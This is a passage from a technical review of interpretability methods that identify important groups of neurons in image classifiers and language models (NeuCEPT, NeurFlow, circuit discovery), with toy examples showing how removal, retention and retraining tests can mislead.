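Because the definition applies to a set of neurons, it can capture information that they carry only in combination. If an output is the XOR of two neurons, its Markov blanket contains both, although neither is informative alone. If two neurons are exact copies, either can replace the other in the set, so there is no unique smallest set. Vu and colleagues assume conditions that exclude this case.

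A Markov blanket doesn't have to be small, either. The cat logit in the first example, 1 + 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃, depends on all three neurons, so all three belong to its blanket unless one activation can be worked out from the others. Likewise, the blanket of a logit computed from a last hidden layer of 2,048 neurons could include all 2,048. In practice, the method selects fewer because it only detects neurons whose link with the logit is clear enough in the available images.

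For earlier layers, Vu and colleagues define a chain of sets that runs backwards from the logit:

S_l = the set S in layer l that maximises I( activations of S ; activations of S_{l+1} )

This problem is provably NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. One shortcut is to compare each layer directly with the logit. It has been proved that the logit's blanket in a layer always lies inside the chain's set for that layer, so any neuron correctly selected for the logit also belongs to the chain's set. But the shortcut may miss other neurons in the chain, and the proof doesn't limit how many.

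To estimate the blankets, they use Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method by Emmanuel Candès and colleagues. A program generates a decoy for every neuron. The decoys' synthetic activations have the same correlations with the other neurons as the real ones do, but the program creates them without using the logit. One then measures how much each neuron and its decoy help to predict the logit:

W_j = score of neuron j − score of its decoy

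A neuron with no information of its own is no better than its decoy, so its W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of neurons at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant neurons reach +t by luck. The method finds the lowest threshold t for which

( 1 + number of neurons with W_j ≤ −t ) / ( number of neurons with W_j ≥ t ) ≤ q

and selects all neurons with W_j ≥ t. (The formula in *NeuCEPT* lacks the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the numerator would then count every neuron below the threshold.) Suppose 20 neurons reach t and one lies below −t. The estimated share of false selections is (1 + 1) / 20, or 10%.

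The number q is the average share of false selections one is willing to accept, and 1 − q is the precision. Vu and colleagues set the precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for a small digit classifier, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier and at 0.6 for Inception-v3. At 0.6, the guarantee allows 40% of the selected neurons to be irrelevant on average, so it only weakly supports a claim about any one of them.

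The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the activations, which has to be estimated. Vu and colleagues report that in tests by Candès and colleagues, errors in this estimate rarely pushed false selections above the limit, though the method then found about 20% fewer relevant variables. The method also can't easily choose between near-duplicate neurons. The usual remedy is to cluster them and test one representative of each cluster, but this hides any backup neurons in the cluster.

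Whether the method finds an XOR pair in practice depends on how one scores the neurons. If the score is a coefficient from a linear regression, both neurons of the pair get about zero, like their decoys, so the estimated Markov blanket would omit them even though they belong to the true one.

### Different mechanisms within one class

Vu and colleagues use the selected neurons to divide the images of a class into clusters with similar activations. They interpret each cluster as a different mechanism, or way for the network to arrive at the same answer.

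In Inception-v3, one neuron separates two clusters of images classified as "goldfish", one of single fish and the other of shoals. For "bee", another neuron separates photographs of a single bee from those dominated by flowers. Each neuron responds to only some of the images in its class, so ranking neurons by average activation would miss both.

The clusters can differ in reliability. CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, was right in 60.6% of the cases it called pneumonia. In one cluster of 180 cases it was right 91.3% of the time, and in another of 150 cases only 36.7%. Heat maps suggested that in the less reliable cluster the network relied on areas near the edge of the image instead of the lungs. A doctor could use such clusters to decide which predictions to check, whether or not the selected neurons cause the errors.

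To test the method on known mechanisms, Vu and colleagues trained a network to recognise the ten digits, then retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones. They expected it to keep treating the five even digits as separate cases, unlike a network trained only to tell even from odd. They clustered the images using the selected neurons and measured how uncertain the digit remained within each cluster. For the retrained network, this uncertainty was lowest with five clusters, matching the five digits in each category. *NeuCEPT* consistently distinguished the two kinds of network, while integrated gradients and three other attribution methods did not in some layers.

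This shows that the selected neurons carry information about the original digits, but not that the network still uses it. The information may be left over from the earlier training, and Vu and colleagues warn that neurons can contain patterns the network doesn't use for a decision. In a separate test, they added random noise to every neuron in a layer except the selected ones. In most settings, the network kept more of its accuracy than when they protected neurons chosen by the other methods. This is better evidence that the selected neurons affect the network's output, but it applies to the selection as a whole and not to the mechanisms.

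### NeurFlow: what a neuron responds to

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, define the importance of a set of neurons by how removing it affects a neuron in the next layer. They begin with the photographs that a network assigns to one class and cut them into about 2,500 patches of full, half and quarter size. They define the concept of a neuron a, written V_a, as the set of 50 patches that activate it most.

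They then remove a set S of neurons from the previous layer and find a's top 50 patches again. The core concept neurons of a are the set whose removal changes the list most:

core set of a = the set S of at most τ neurons that minimises | V_a(without S) ∩ V_a |

The vertical bars stand for the number of patches on both lists. If 10 of the original 50 remain after a removal, the loss is 10/50 = 0.2, and a lower loss means a greater change. The default for τ is 16.

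This loss measures what the neuron responds to, not how strongly. If a removal halves a's activation on every patch, the ranking stays the same and the loss is 1, as it would be if the activation hadn't changed. Yet halving the activation could easily change the network's decision.

To avoid searching through all sets, Cao and colleagues score each neuron s of the previous layer separately with integrated gradients:

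T(a, s, V_a) = sum over the 50 patches of [ x · average of ∂y/∂x ]

Here x is the activation of s and y is the activation of a. The average runs over 50 steps as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. In a convolutional layer, one also sums the results over all positions of the map. The 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores become the core set.

The procedure starts from the logit of the class and works backwards. It finds 16 core neurons for the logit, then 16 for each of those, and so on towards the input. Many neurons appear in several core sets, so the number of core neurons in each layer grows by less than a factor of 16 at each step. The results depend little on how many patches define a concept. Core sets found with 30 to 190 patches share, on average, at least 14 of their 16 neurons with the sets found with 50 patches.

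### From core neurons to groups

One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as flower petals and animal fur. Cao and colleagues therefore sort the 50 patches of each neuron into clusters according to the average activations they produce in the previous layer. They call these clusters semantic groups. A connection between a core neuron s and its target a then has a separate weight for each semantic group j of the target:

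w(a, s, j) = T(a, s, j) / Σ |T(a, s′, j)|, with s′ running over all core neurons of a

If a target had three core neurons with scores of 3, 1 and −1 on its petal patches, their weights would be 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The same neurons could have quite different weights on its fur patches.

The method groups the core neurons by clustering their semantic groups. Two neurons belong to the same group if a semantic group of one falls into the same cluster as a semantic group of the other. A neuron that responds to both petals and fur can therefore belong to two groups, whereas the partitions in Hedonic Neurons put each neuron in only one. The weight between two groups in adjacent layers is the sum of the weights between their neurons. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, then describes each group's patches.

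NeurFlow groups neurons that respond to similar patches, but the neurons in a group need not have a joint effect. Suppose a later neuron detects a car only when both a wheel and a window are present. The wheel neuron and the window neuron form an AND pair, but NeurFlow is likely to put them in different groups because they respond to different patches. Three neurons that each detect wheels would form one group, and they may well be backups for one another. All of these neurons can be in the core set, but the grouping doesn't show which of them depend on each other.

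### Results in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet. They first compared core sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons with random sets of the same size from the same layer. For each size, they used 50 target neurons and 100 random sets per target, which gave 15,000 comparisons per layer across the three sizes. In every layer tested, removing the core set changed the target's patches more, on average, than removing a random set did. In the few cases where a random set had a larger effect, the difference was negligible.

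They conclude that the core sets are close to optimal, but a comparison with random sets can't show this. If one set in a million were clearly better than the core set, a layer of 2,048 channels would have about 4 × 10³³ such sets of 16 channels, yet a random sample of 15,000 sets would probably contain none of them.

Cao and colleagues compared the core sets with a simpler selection of 16 neurons, chosen by the size of their weights leading to the target. The core sets' loss was lower by an average of 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 patches per concept, the core sets therefore changed about four more patches than the weight-based sets in ResNet50, and less than one more in GoogLeNet.

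The next experiment measured accuracy on 50 randomly chosen classes after masking either the core neurons or everything else in the chosen layers. Masking core neurons lowered accuracy more than masking equally many random ones. The difference was largest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where accuracy fell almost to zero with the core neurons masked and hardly at all with random neurons masked. Keeping only the core neurons preserved far more accuracy than keeping only random ones. Results were unstable when τ was 4 or 8, but in a further test on ten classes, the accuracy losses became negligible when τ was 20 or 24.

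The selected neurons clearly affect the decision, but random sets are a weak comparison because many neurons in a large network have little to do with any one class. Scoring neurons individually would also have picked most of the selected ones. Averaged over layers, NeurFlow's core neurons overlapped with an equal number chosen by NeuronMCT by 72% in ResNet50 and 79% in GoogLeNet. Their overlap with NeuCEPT's selections was only 49% and 56%. The lower overlap makes sense because a neuron can contribute to a logit without carrying information about it.

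Cao and colleagues also checked whether the core sets leave out anything important. They enlarged the sets by 50%, adding the remaining neurons with the highest NeuronMCT scores. The larger sets made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved performance by 25% at one layer of GoogLeNet. They take the ResNet50 result as a sign that the core sets are complete. But NeuronMCT gives dormant backups a score of zero, so this test would not have added any.

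### The "bee" case

Kim and colleagues had earlier used photo captions to argue that ResNet50 is biased towards answering "bee" when a photo contains flower petals. Captions show only that petals and the answer occur together, so Cao and colleagues tested the claim by masking neurons.

In the last block of ResNet50, they found three groups of core neurons for "bee". One responds to pink petals, one to green backgrounds and one to bees. To measure whether a group responds to an image, they divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean, which is high only if all the neurons are active. With values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.68. Since one inactive neuron can lower the result so much, they use only the five neurons closest to the centre of each group.

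Most photographs that the network wrongly classified as bees had high values for the groups of neurons for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers masked these groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer answered "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. The images whose "bee" logit fell most after masking each group showed petals, green backgrounds or bees, as expected. The experiment supports the claim about petals and reveals a second bias, towards green backgrounds, that the captions had not revealed.

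This result is weaker evidence that finding such biases requires groups of neurons. The last block of ResNet50 connects to the logits only through averaging and a weighted sum, so a group's effect on the "bee" logit is the sum of its members' effects. The groups are still useful because they sort the neurons by what those neurons respond to. Cao and colleagues report consistent results in other layers, where a group's effect can differ from that sum, but they don't compare the damage from disabling a group with the damage from disabling its members individually.

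NeurFlow also compared its groups with groups formed from NeuCEPT's neurons, using one misclassified image for each of three classes. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", masking NeuCEPT's groups had no effect, while masking NeurFlow's groups changed the probabilities substantially. For "bee", masking either method's groups changed the answer. Three images are too few to rank the methods in general, but the results are consistent with the idea that neurons can carry information about an answer without contributing to it.

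### A goal for sets and scores for single neurons

The core set is defined by the effect of removing all its members together, but NeurFlow chooses each member by its own score. The following example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a target neuron's activation is

y = 3 · min(1, h₁ + h₂ + h₃) + 0.9h₄ + 0.9h₅

and all five inputs are 1. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are backups for one another, because any one of them is enough for the first term. Integrated gradients gives them a score of 1 each, and neurons 4 and 5 a score of 0.9 each. For simplicity, take the drop in y as the measure of change instead of the patches.

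| Neurons removed | Sum of separate scores | Actual drop in y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

If two neurons may be removed, selecting by score gives two of the backups, and removing them changes nothing. Neurons 4 and 5 would have been the best choice. If three may be removed, selecting by score gives the best set. The quality of the selection therefore depends on whether τ is large enough to include all the backups.

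A greedy search would remeasure the effect of each possible removal after every choice. Finding 16 of 2,048 neurons this way takes 32,648 removals for each target, which is a lot of computation but feasible. In the example, the search correctly selects neurons 4 and 5 when two removals are allowed. When three are allowed, it misses the best set because it starts with 4 and 5 again, then gains nothing by removing a single backup. Conditional co-ablation also remeasures candidates after a removal, but it needs a known starting set.

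Cao and colleagues measured how well the scores predict the effects of removing sets of neurons. For 10 target neurons, they removed 500 random sets of up to 50 neurons and compared each loss with the sum of the absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in all layers and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It weakened as the sets grew, which the researchers consider acceptable because they are interested in small sets. But a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation, so in some layers the scores are only a rough guide even for single neurons.

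The decline probably has other causes besides joint effects. The loss can't fall below zero, so once a removal has replaced nearly all 50 patches, removing more neurons can hardly change the loss. Adding up absolute scores also ignores cancellation. If one neuron raises the target's activation by 5 and another lowers it by 5, their absolute scores sum to 10, but removing both may leave the activation unchanged. To separate these causes, one could measure the target's activation instead of the patches and add up the scores with their signs. The remaining error would be better evidence of joint effects.

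### What counts as a group

Researchers also use "group" for lists of neurons whose effects don't depend on one another. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) describe "collaborative neurons" that are jointly responsible for a concept such as "mammal". They train a linear classifier to recognise the concept from one layer's activations, estimate each neuron's Shapley value in that classifier, and take the ten neurons with the highest values. These values don't show which neurons depend on each other, and they describe the added classifier rather than the network's own decision.

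| Method | What a group consists of | How the method chooses members |
|---|---|---|
| Critical pathways | Neurons that contribute most to one answer | Each neuron's own contribution |
| NeuCEPT | Neurons in a layer that hold information about a class's logit | Each neuron's advantage over its decoy |
| NeurFlow, core set | Neurons whose removal changes what a later neuron responds to | Each neuron's own integrated gradient |
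| NeurFlow, group | Core neurons that respond to similar patches | Clustering by activations |
| HINT | Neurons useful for recognising one concept | Each neuron's Shapley value |

None of these methods selects neurons by measuring the joint effect of the final group. NeuCEPT's goal is the closest to finding neurons that are needed together, but its estimates may miss them.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) also traces groups of neurons across the layers of image networks, but avoids scoring all combinations because their number grows exponentially. It connects two neurons in neighbouring layers if the later one is sensitive to the earlier one and the two share enough of their most activating images. Because it builds the set from pairs, it can still miss a neuron that matters only in combination with two or more others.

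*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores a whole set of neurons at once. It searches for a path with at least one neuron in each layer of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. The method raises the activations of all neurons on the path together from zero to their actual values and adds up their integrated gradients. When all the neurons are in one layer and the rest of that layer stays fixed, this sum equals the change in output from removing the whole set. The sum is therefore 1 for each of the AND, OR and additive pairs, which is the correct damage for the pair.

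The joint score evaluates a given set of neurons but does not provide a way to find one. A network with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has about 7 × 10⁴¹ paths with one neuron per layer, even more than the number of groups of 16 neurons in the last block of ResNet50.

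## How can a claim that a group is important be tested?

Once a method has proposed a group of neurons, researchers can check it by removal, retention or retraining. In a removal test, they ablate the group and measure how much the network's performance drops. In a retention test, they keep the group, ablate the rest of the layer or network, and measure how much performance remains. In a retraining test, they retrain part of the network after the ablation. The tests measure different things, so a group can pass one and fail another.

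### Removal and retention in a network of three neurons

Take again the network whose output is 1 if neuron 1 and at least one of neurons 2 and 3 work, and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Output without the group (removal test) | Output with only the group (retention test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest groups that produce the whole output by themselves are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The smallest groups whose removal breaks the output are {1} and {2, 3}. No group is on both lists. The network can't lose both neurons 2 and 3, but those two produce nothing by themselves. Neurons 1 and 2 do produce the whole output, but the network can do without neuron 2 as long as neuron 3 works. This network therefore has no single "important group", even once the test is specified, because two groups pass each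 test.

A sufficient group must share at least one neuron with every group whose removal breaks the output. Otherwise, one could remove the breaking group and leave the sufficient group intact. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the smallest sufficient group is the smallest group with a member in every breaking group, and that the smallest breaking group is the smallest group with a member in every sufficient group. The theorem assumes that adding neurons to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. This assumption can fail in real networks, because an added neuron may push the output away from the right answer.

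Chen and colleagues derive a matching rule for AND and OR combinations. The smallest group that preserves the output contains every member of each AND and one member of each OR. The same rule, with AND and OR swapped, gives the smallest group whose removal eliminates all the contributions. In GPT-2-small, they compared circuits of connections found by the usual damaging search with circuits found by their combined search, which also restores activations. At equal size, both kinds reproduced the model's output about equally well when kept alone, so a retention test alone would not have shown the difference between them. Removing the combined-search circuits did more damage, because they included more of the backups.

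They also checked their labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND combinations, but did little for OR combinations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that components in series also behave like an AND. If a later attention head depends on an earlier one, removing either breaks the chain. The AND pattern therefore shows that both components are needed, but not that they supply different information.

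### How small is the smallest group?

Papers often call a group minimal, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 copy x₁, components 4 and 5 each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, so the output equals x₂.

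| What "minimal" requires of a sufficient group | Example |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: removing some particular component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal: removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal: removing any one or more components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal: no smaller group suffices | 1 |

Component 1 suffices without components 2 and 3, which only cancel each other. But the group {1, 2, 3} fails if it loses any one member, so each member looks essential. A removal test on the full toy network can also mislead. Removing component 2 makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, but only because nothing then cancels component 3.

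A common search goes through the components once and deletes each one that isn't needed to preserve the output. In the three-neuron network, it ends with {1, 3} if it tries deleting neuron 2 before neuron 3, and with {1, 2} if it tries neuron 3 first. Both groups are as small as possible, but in general this search guarantees only a quasi-minimal group. Repeating it until no single component can be deleted guarantees a locally minimal group.

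Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse how hard it is to find the smallest important groups of neurons in fully connected networks. Deciding whether any group of at most u neurons suffices on a given input is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether removing at most u neurons can change the answer. If the group must suffice on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The problem remains hard in shallow networks. Finding a group that is only close to the smallest size is also hard, under all five kinds of approximation they consider.

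Quasi-minimal groups are easy to find. If the network's answer is wrong with no neurons on and right with all of them on, then switching them on one at a time, in any fixed order, must at some step turn a wrong answer into a right one. Repeatedly halving the range of steps locates such a step in at most 15 runs for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. Removing the last neuron added makes the answer wrong again, but the group may still include thousands of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that searches which delete one component at a time often find only quasi-minimal groups. That would help explain why the circuits found by these searches often contain superfluous parts and vary between tasks and settings.

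These results describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. Hadad and colleagues use the relation between sufficient and breaking groups to find a lower limit on the size of any sufficient group. They collect breaking groups of one component, then of two, then of three. After each round, they calculate the smallest group that has a member in every breaking group found so far, and its size is the limit. In the three-neuron network, the first round finds {1}, but neuron 1 alone doesn't suffice. The second round finds {2, 3}, so the candidate becomes {1, 2} or {1, 3}, and both suffice. In small image classifiers, some groups from the simple search matched the limit, so they were among the smallest possible.

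### When different searches find different groups

Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the sufficient groups is also intractable, so one usually can't know how many alternatives a reported group has. Repeating a search gives some indication. Chen and colleagues ran each of their searches with 30 random seeds on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. With one method and circuits of 5,000 connections, the circuits found by the damaging search differed from one another by an average of about 510 more connections than those found by the combined search. A search that keeps only one member of an OR can choose a different member each time.

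Changing the scoring method can matter even more. Li and Subramani scored components in two ways, one based on integrated gradients and one that passes credit backwards from layer to layer. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits with an index of 0.23 when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Two equally large circuits with an index of 0.23 share about 37% of their members. With heads and MLP blocks, circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 when both were found with integrated gradients, so changing the scoring method affected the circuit more than changing the task did.

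Low overlap may mean that both groups are valid alternatives or that one method made more errors, so each group has to pass the tests separately. If several groups pass, the neurons they share deserve particular attention. In the three-neuron network, both of the smallest sufficient groups contain neuron 1, together with either neuron 2 or neuron 3.

Researchers can test every possible removal from a group of moderate size. A group of ten neurons has 1,024 subsets, so running the network 1,024 times per input, removing a different subset each time and leaving the rest of the network intact, shows exactly which members can replace one another. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this kind of check remains feasible for small groups, however large the network is.

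### What the replacement value can change

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen input. Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ and h₂, each of which is 0 on a random half of the images and 2 on the other half, independently of the other. A later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), so its output is 1 when both activations are 2. On such an image, setting h₂ to zero lowers the output to 0, and so does setting it to its mean of 1, a value it never has.

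With resample ablation, neuron 2 gets the value 2 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5 and the measured damage is half as large. *The Hydra Effect* explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many replacements. It says resampling is probably the most principled choice because every replacement occurs naturally. For a group, this holds only if all the members' activations come from the same input, because drawing each from a different input could produce combinations that never occur.

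*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. A group that performs the same necessary computation on every reference input will therefore look unimportant. This helps separate one task from general grammar, for example, but it also makes any claim about a group's importance relative to the chosen reference inputs.

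Retention tests are especially sensitive to the replacement value because they replace almost all activations. If a group contains 5% of the neurons, the test replaces the activations of the other 95%. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* found that maintaining good performance in language models required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The size of a "sufficient" group therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

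Hadad and colleagues measured this sensitivity in small image classifiers, using neurons as units for handwritten digits and filters for three other datasets. They first used zero or mean ablation to search for groups that kept the logits within a set tolerance. They then used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement for every value in a continuous range, to check whether the tolerance still held when the replacement activations came from any input in a continuous region. It held in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of ablation. When they used the verifier during the search, they found groups of about the same size that always passed, but the average search took between 3 and 90 minutes instead of less than a second.

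### Retraining and reused data

Retraining lets the remaining neurons adapt to the ablation, which can hide a group's importance. In the three-neuron network, removing neuron 1 destroys the output. If neurons 2 and 3 are then retrained, they might produce the output without it, and neuron 1 will look replaceable even though the original network depended on it. Training a group by itself, as Clauw and colleagues did with their synergistic neurons, can instead make the group look more important than it was.

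A removal test can also overstate a group's importance if researchers use the same images to choose the group and to test it. Suppose that removing any one of 1,000 candidate groups does no damage, but each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The group that appears most important will show a drop in accuracy of about 3.2 points, although its expected drop on new images is zero. Li and Subramani therefore selected circuits on 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

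Testing a group on new examples still checks only a sample of the possible inputs. Hadad and colleagues selected groups using sampled images, then used the verifier to check every image within a small distance of those samples. The groups stayed within the tolerance in 46.5% of cases for CIFAR-10 photographs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for TaxiNet, another image dataset. A single bad image within that distance counts as a failure, so a group that fails may still work on nearly all images. Groups that passed everywhere were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for the digits, compared with 12.6 for the groups selected from samples.

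### Which groups to compare with

Removing enough neurons damages any network, so a group's damage means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is a random group of the same size. Li and Subramani also match the types of component and calculate

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model's accuracy is 90% when intact, 80% without the random group and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. The random group should have the same mix of component types as the circuit because MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random group would consist almost entirely of attention heads.

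When the units were heads and MLP blocks, removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing its random control. But removing the circuit for another task often did about as much damage. Averaged over tasks and models, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second scoring method. When the units were neurons, removing a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. A claim that a group matters for a particular task or class therefore needs a second baseline, a group chosen in the same way for a different task or class.

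Neither baseline shows that scoring groups is better than scoring neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, five of which each add 10 percentage points to accuracy, while the others add nothing. If a group method finds these five, removing them lowers accuracy by 50 points, compared with an average of 2.5 for five random neurons. But ranking the neurons by leave-one-out ablation would have found the same five.

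Now suppose two of the other neurons are backups for each other and together supply another 30 points. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. If only two neurons may be removed, removing the two with the highest individual scores loses 20 points, while removing the backup pair loses 30. A method that finds the pair therefore shows an advantage of scoring neurons in groups. A test of this in a real network must compare the group with an equally large group of the neurons that score best individually, using the same layers, test images and replacement value. The individual scoring method must also be a good one, because beating a ranking that is no better than chance shows little more than beating random groups does.

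The main methods for image classifiers and language models used different baselines.

| Method | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by single scores | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Shapley | yes | leave-one-out, weight size, response size, conductance | – |
| Hedonic Neurons | yes | no | clusters of neurons with similar activations |
| O-information search on MNIST | yes | mutual information with the label | – |
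| NeurFlow | yes | size of the weights leading to the target neuron | groups formed from NeuCEPT's neurons |

Neuron Shapley and NeurFlow's core sets rank neurons by individual scores, so their comparisons show that one single-neuron score is better than another. The O-information search comes closer to the needed comparison because it scores whole groups and uses a single-neuron ranking as a baseline. But that ranking did no better than random choice, and the test involved retraining. Conditional co-ablation provides a more direct comparison. It ranked the backup heads in GPT-2-small much better than single ablation did, although someone had to supply the main heads first.

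### Are the largest weights the most important?

Engineers often shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights, on the assumption that large weights matter most. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in three ways. They studied single weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", so the results don't apply directly to whole neurons. They trained three convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They then ranked each network's weights by absolute value and divided them into ten equal intervals.

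In the first experiment, they set one weight at a time to zero and ranked the weights by how much accuracy fell. At best, slightly more than 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also in the top 10% of this ranking, compared with an expected 10% if size and rank were unrelated. A weight's size therefore predicts its importance better than chance, but still poorly.

The true relationship may be stronger, because the ranking by accuracy is noisy. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and the test set has only 6,000 images, so one more error lowers accuracy by 0.017 percentage points. Removing a single weight will often change no answers, so huge numbers of weights are tied. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment is most reliable for LeNet. The results for the lower intervals are harder to interpret. The ten values given by the printed formula would add up to 10, but the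 reported values are all about 0.25 or less, so the researchers must have calculated them differently. For the top interval, the formula reduces to the overlap.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed all the weights in an interval at once, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing. For comparison, they made the same change to a random 10% of the network's weights and averaged the results over ten draws. The abstract reports losses of 45–80% for the largest weights "under certain operations", and 3–7% for random ones. The full results for the two ResNets on both datasets cover a wider range.

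| Change to the weights | Loss, largest 10% | Loss, random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting a constant | 15.7–45.2% | 2.4–10.7% |
| Multiplying or dividing | 55.6–79.3% | 2.5–5.1% |

The paper describes these losses as percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the original accuracy. Its charts suggest that ResNet-18 originally classified only about 40% of Mini-ImageNet images correctly, so it couldn't have lost the 72 points reported for one change.

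Multiplying or dividing changes large weights more than small ones, so it inherently favours the top interval. Adding or subtracting a constant is fairer, and changing the largest weights this way still did more damage than changing random ones every time. However, the researchers chose the size of each change by finding the smallest one with a measurable effect on the top interval. In one case, when they subtracted a constant from weights in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, three of the lower intervals lost 21.4% each, more than the 15.7% of the top interval. The paper gives no estimates of random variation, so it is unclear how much such exceptions matter.

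Several lower intervals did less damage than the random 10%, but their effects aren't necessarily noise. About a tenth of a random selection from the whole network comes from the top interval, and these members may cause much of the selection's damage. Random groups are a stricter baseline when they can include members of the group under test. Li and Subramani avoid this overlap by drawing their controls only from outside the circuit.

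In the third experiment, Chen, Yin and colleagues set the weights in one interval to zero, held them there and retrained the remaining weights for 20 passes through the data. Without the largest 10% of weights, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (chance level) and did not recover. LeNet also lost accuracy but stayed above chance. The abstract gives a lasting loss of only 10–20%, which doesn't fit the ResNet results. When the researchers removed any other interval, retraining restored the accuracy. They acknowledge that removing so many large weights may leave the network with too little capacity.

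They then divided the top interval more finely. In the ResNets, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered almost fully when other parts of the interval were removed. In ResNet-18, the top 0.1% contains about 11,000 weights, compared with about 1.1 million in the top 10%.

The normalisation layers in standard ResNets may explain this. They multiply each filter's output by a learned scale, which usually starts at 1, far above the typical weight inside a filter. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales (0.04% of its weights), and ResNet-50 has 26,560 (0.11%). If the ranking included the scales, removing the top band would have switched off whole filters, and retraining couldn't have switched them back on because the removed weights had to stay at zero. The original LeNet-5 has no such layers. Ranking only the weights inside the filters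 would test this explanation.

The three measures give different results for the largest weights. Most of these weights do not rank among the most important when removed one at a time. The network is very sensitive to changes in them as a group, but only a small fraction seem irreplaceable after retraining. A group can therefore get a high score because of a few members, in which case it would be misleading to call the whole group important.

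The same can happen with a group of neurons. If removing one member does as much damage as removing all 16, the other 15 may be irrelevant, or the 16 may form an AND group. To find out which, one has to remove each member separately. In an AND group, every removal does the full damage. If only one does, the other members may be irrelevant or, like neurons 2 and 3 in the three-neuron network, backups for one another.
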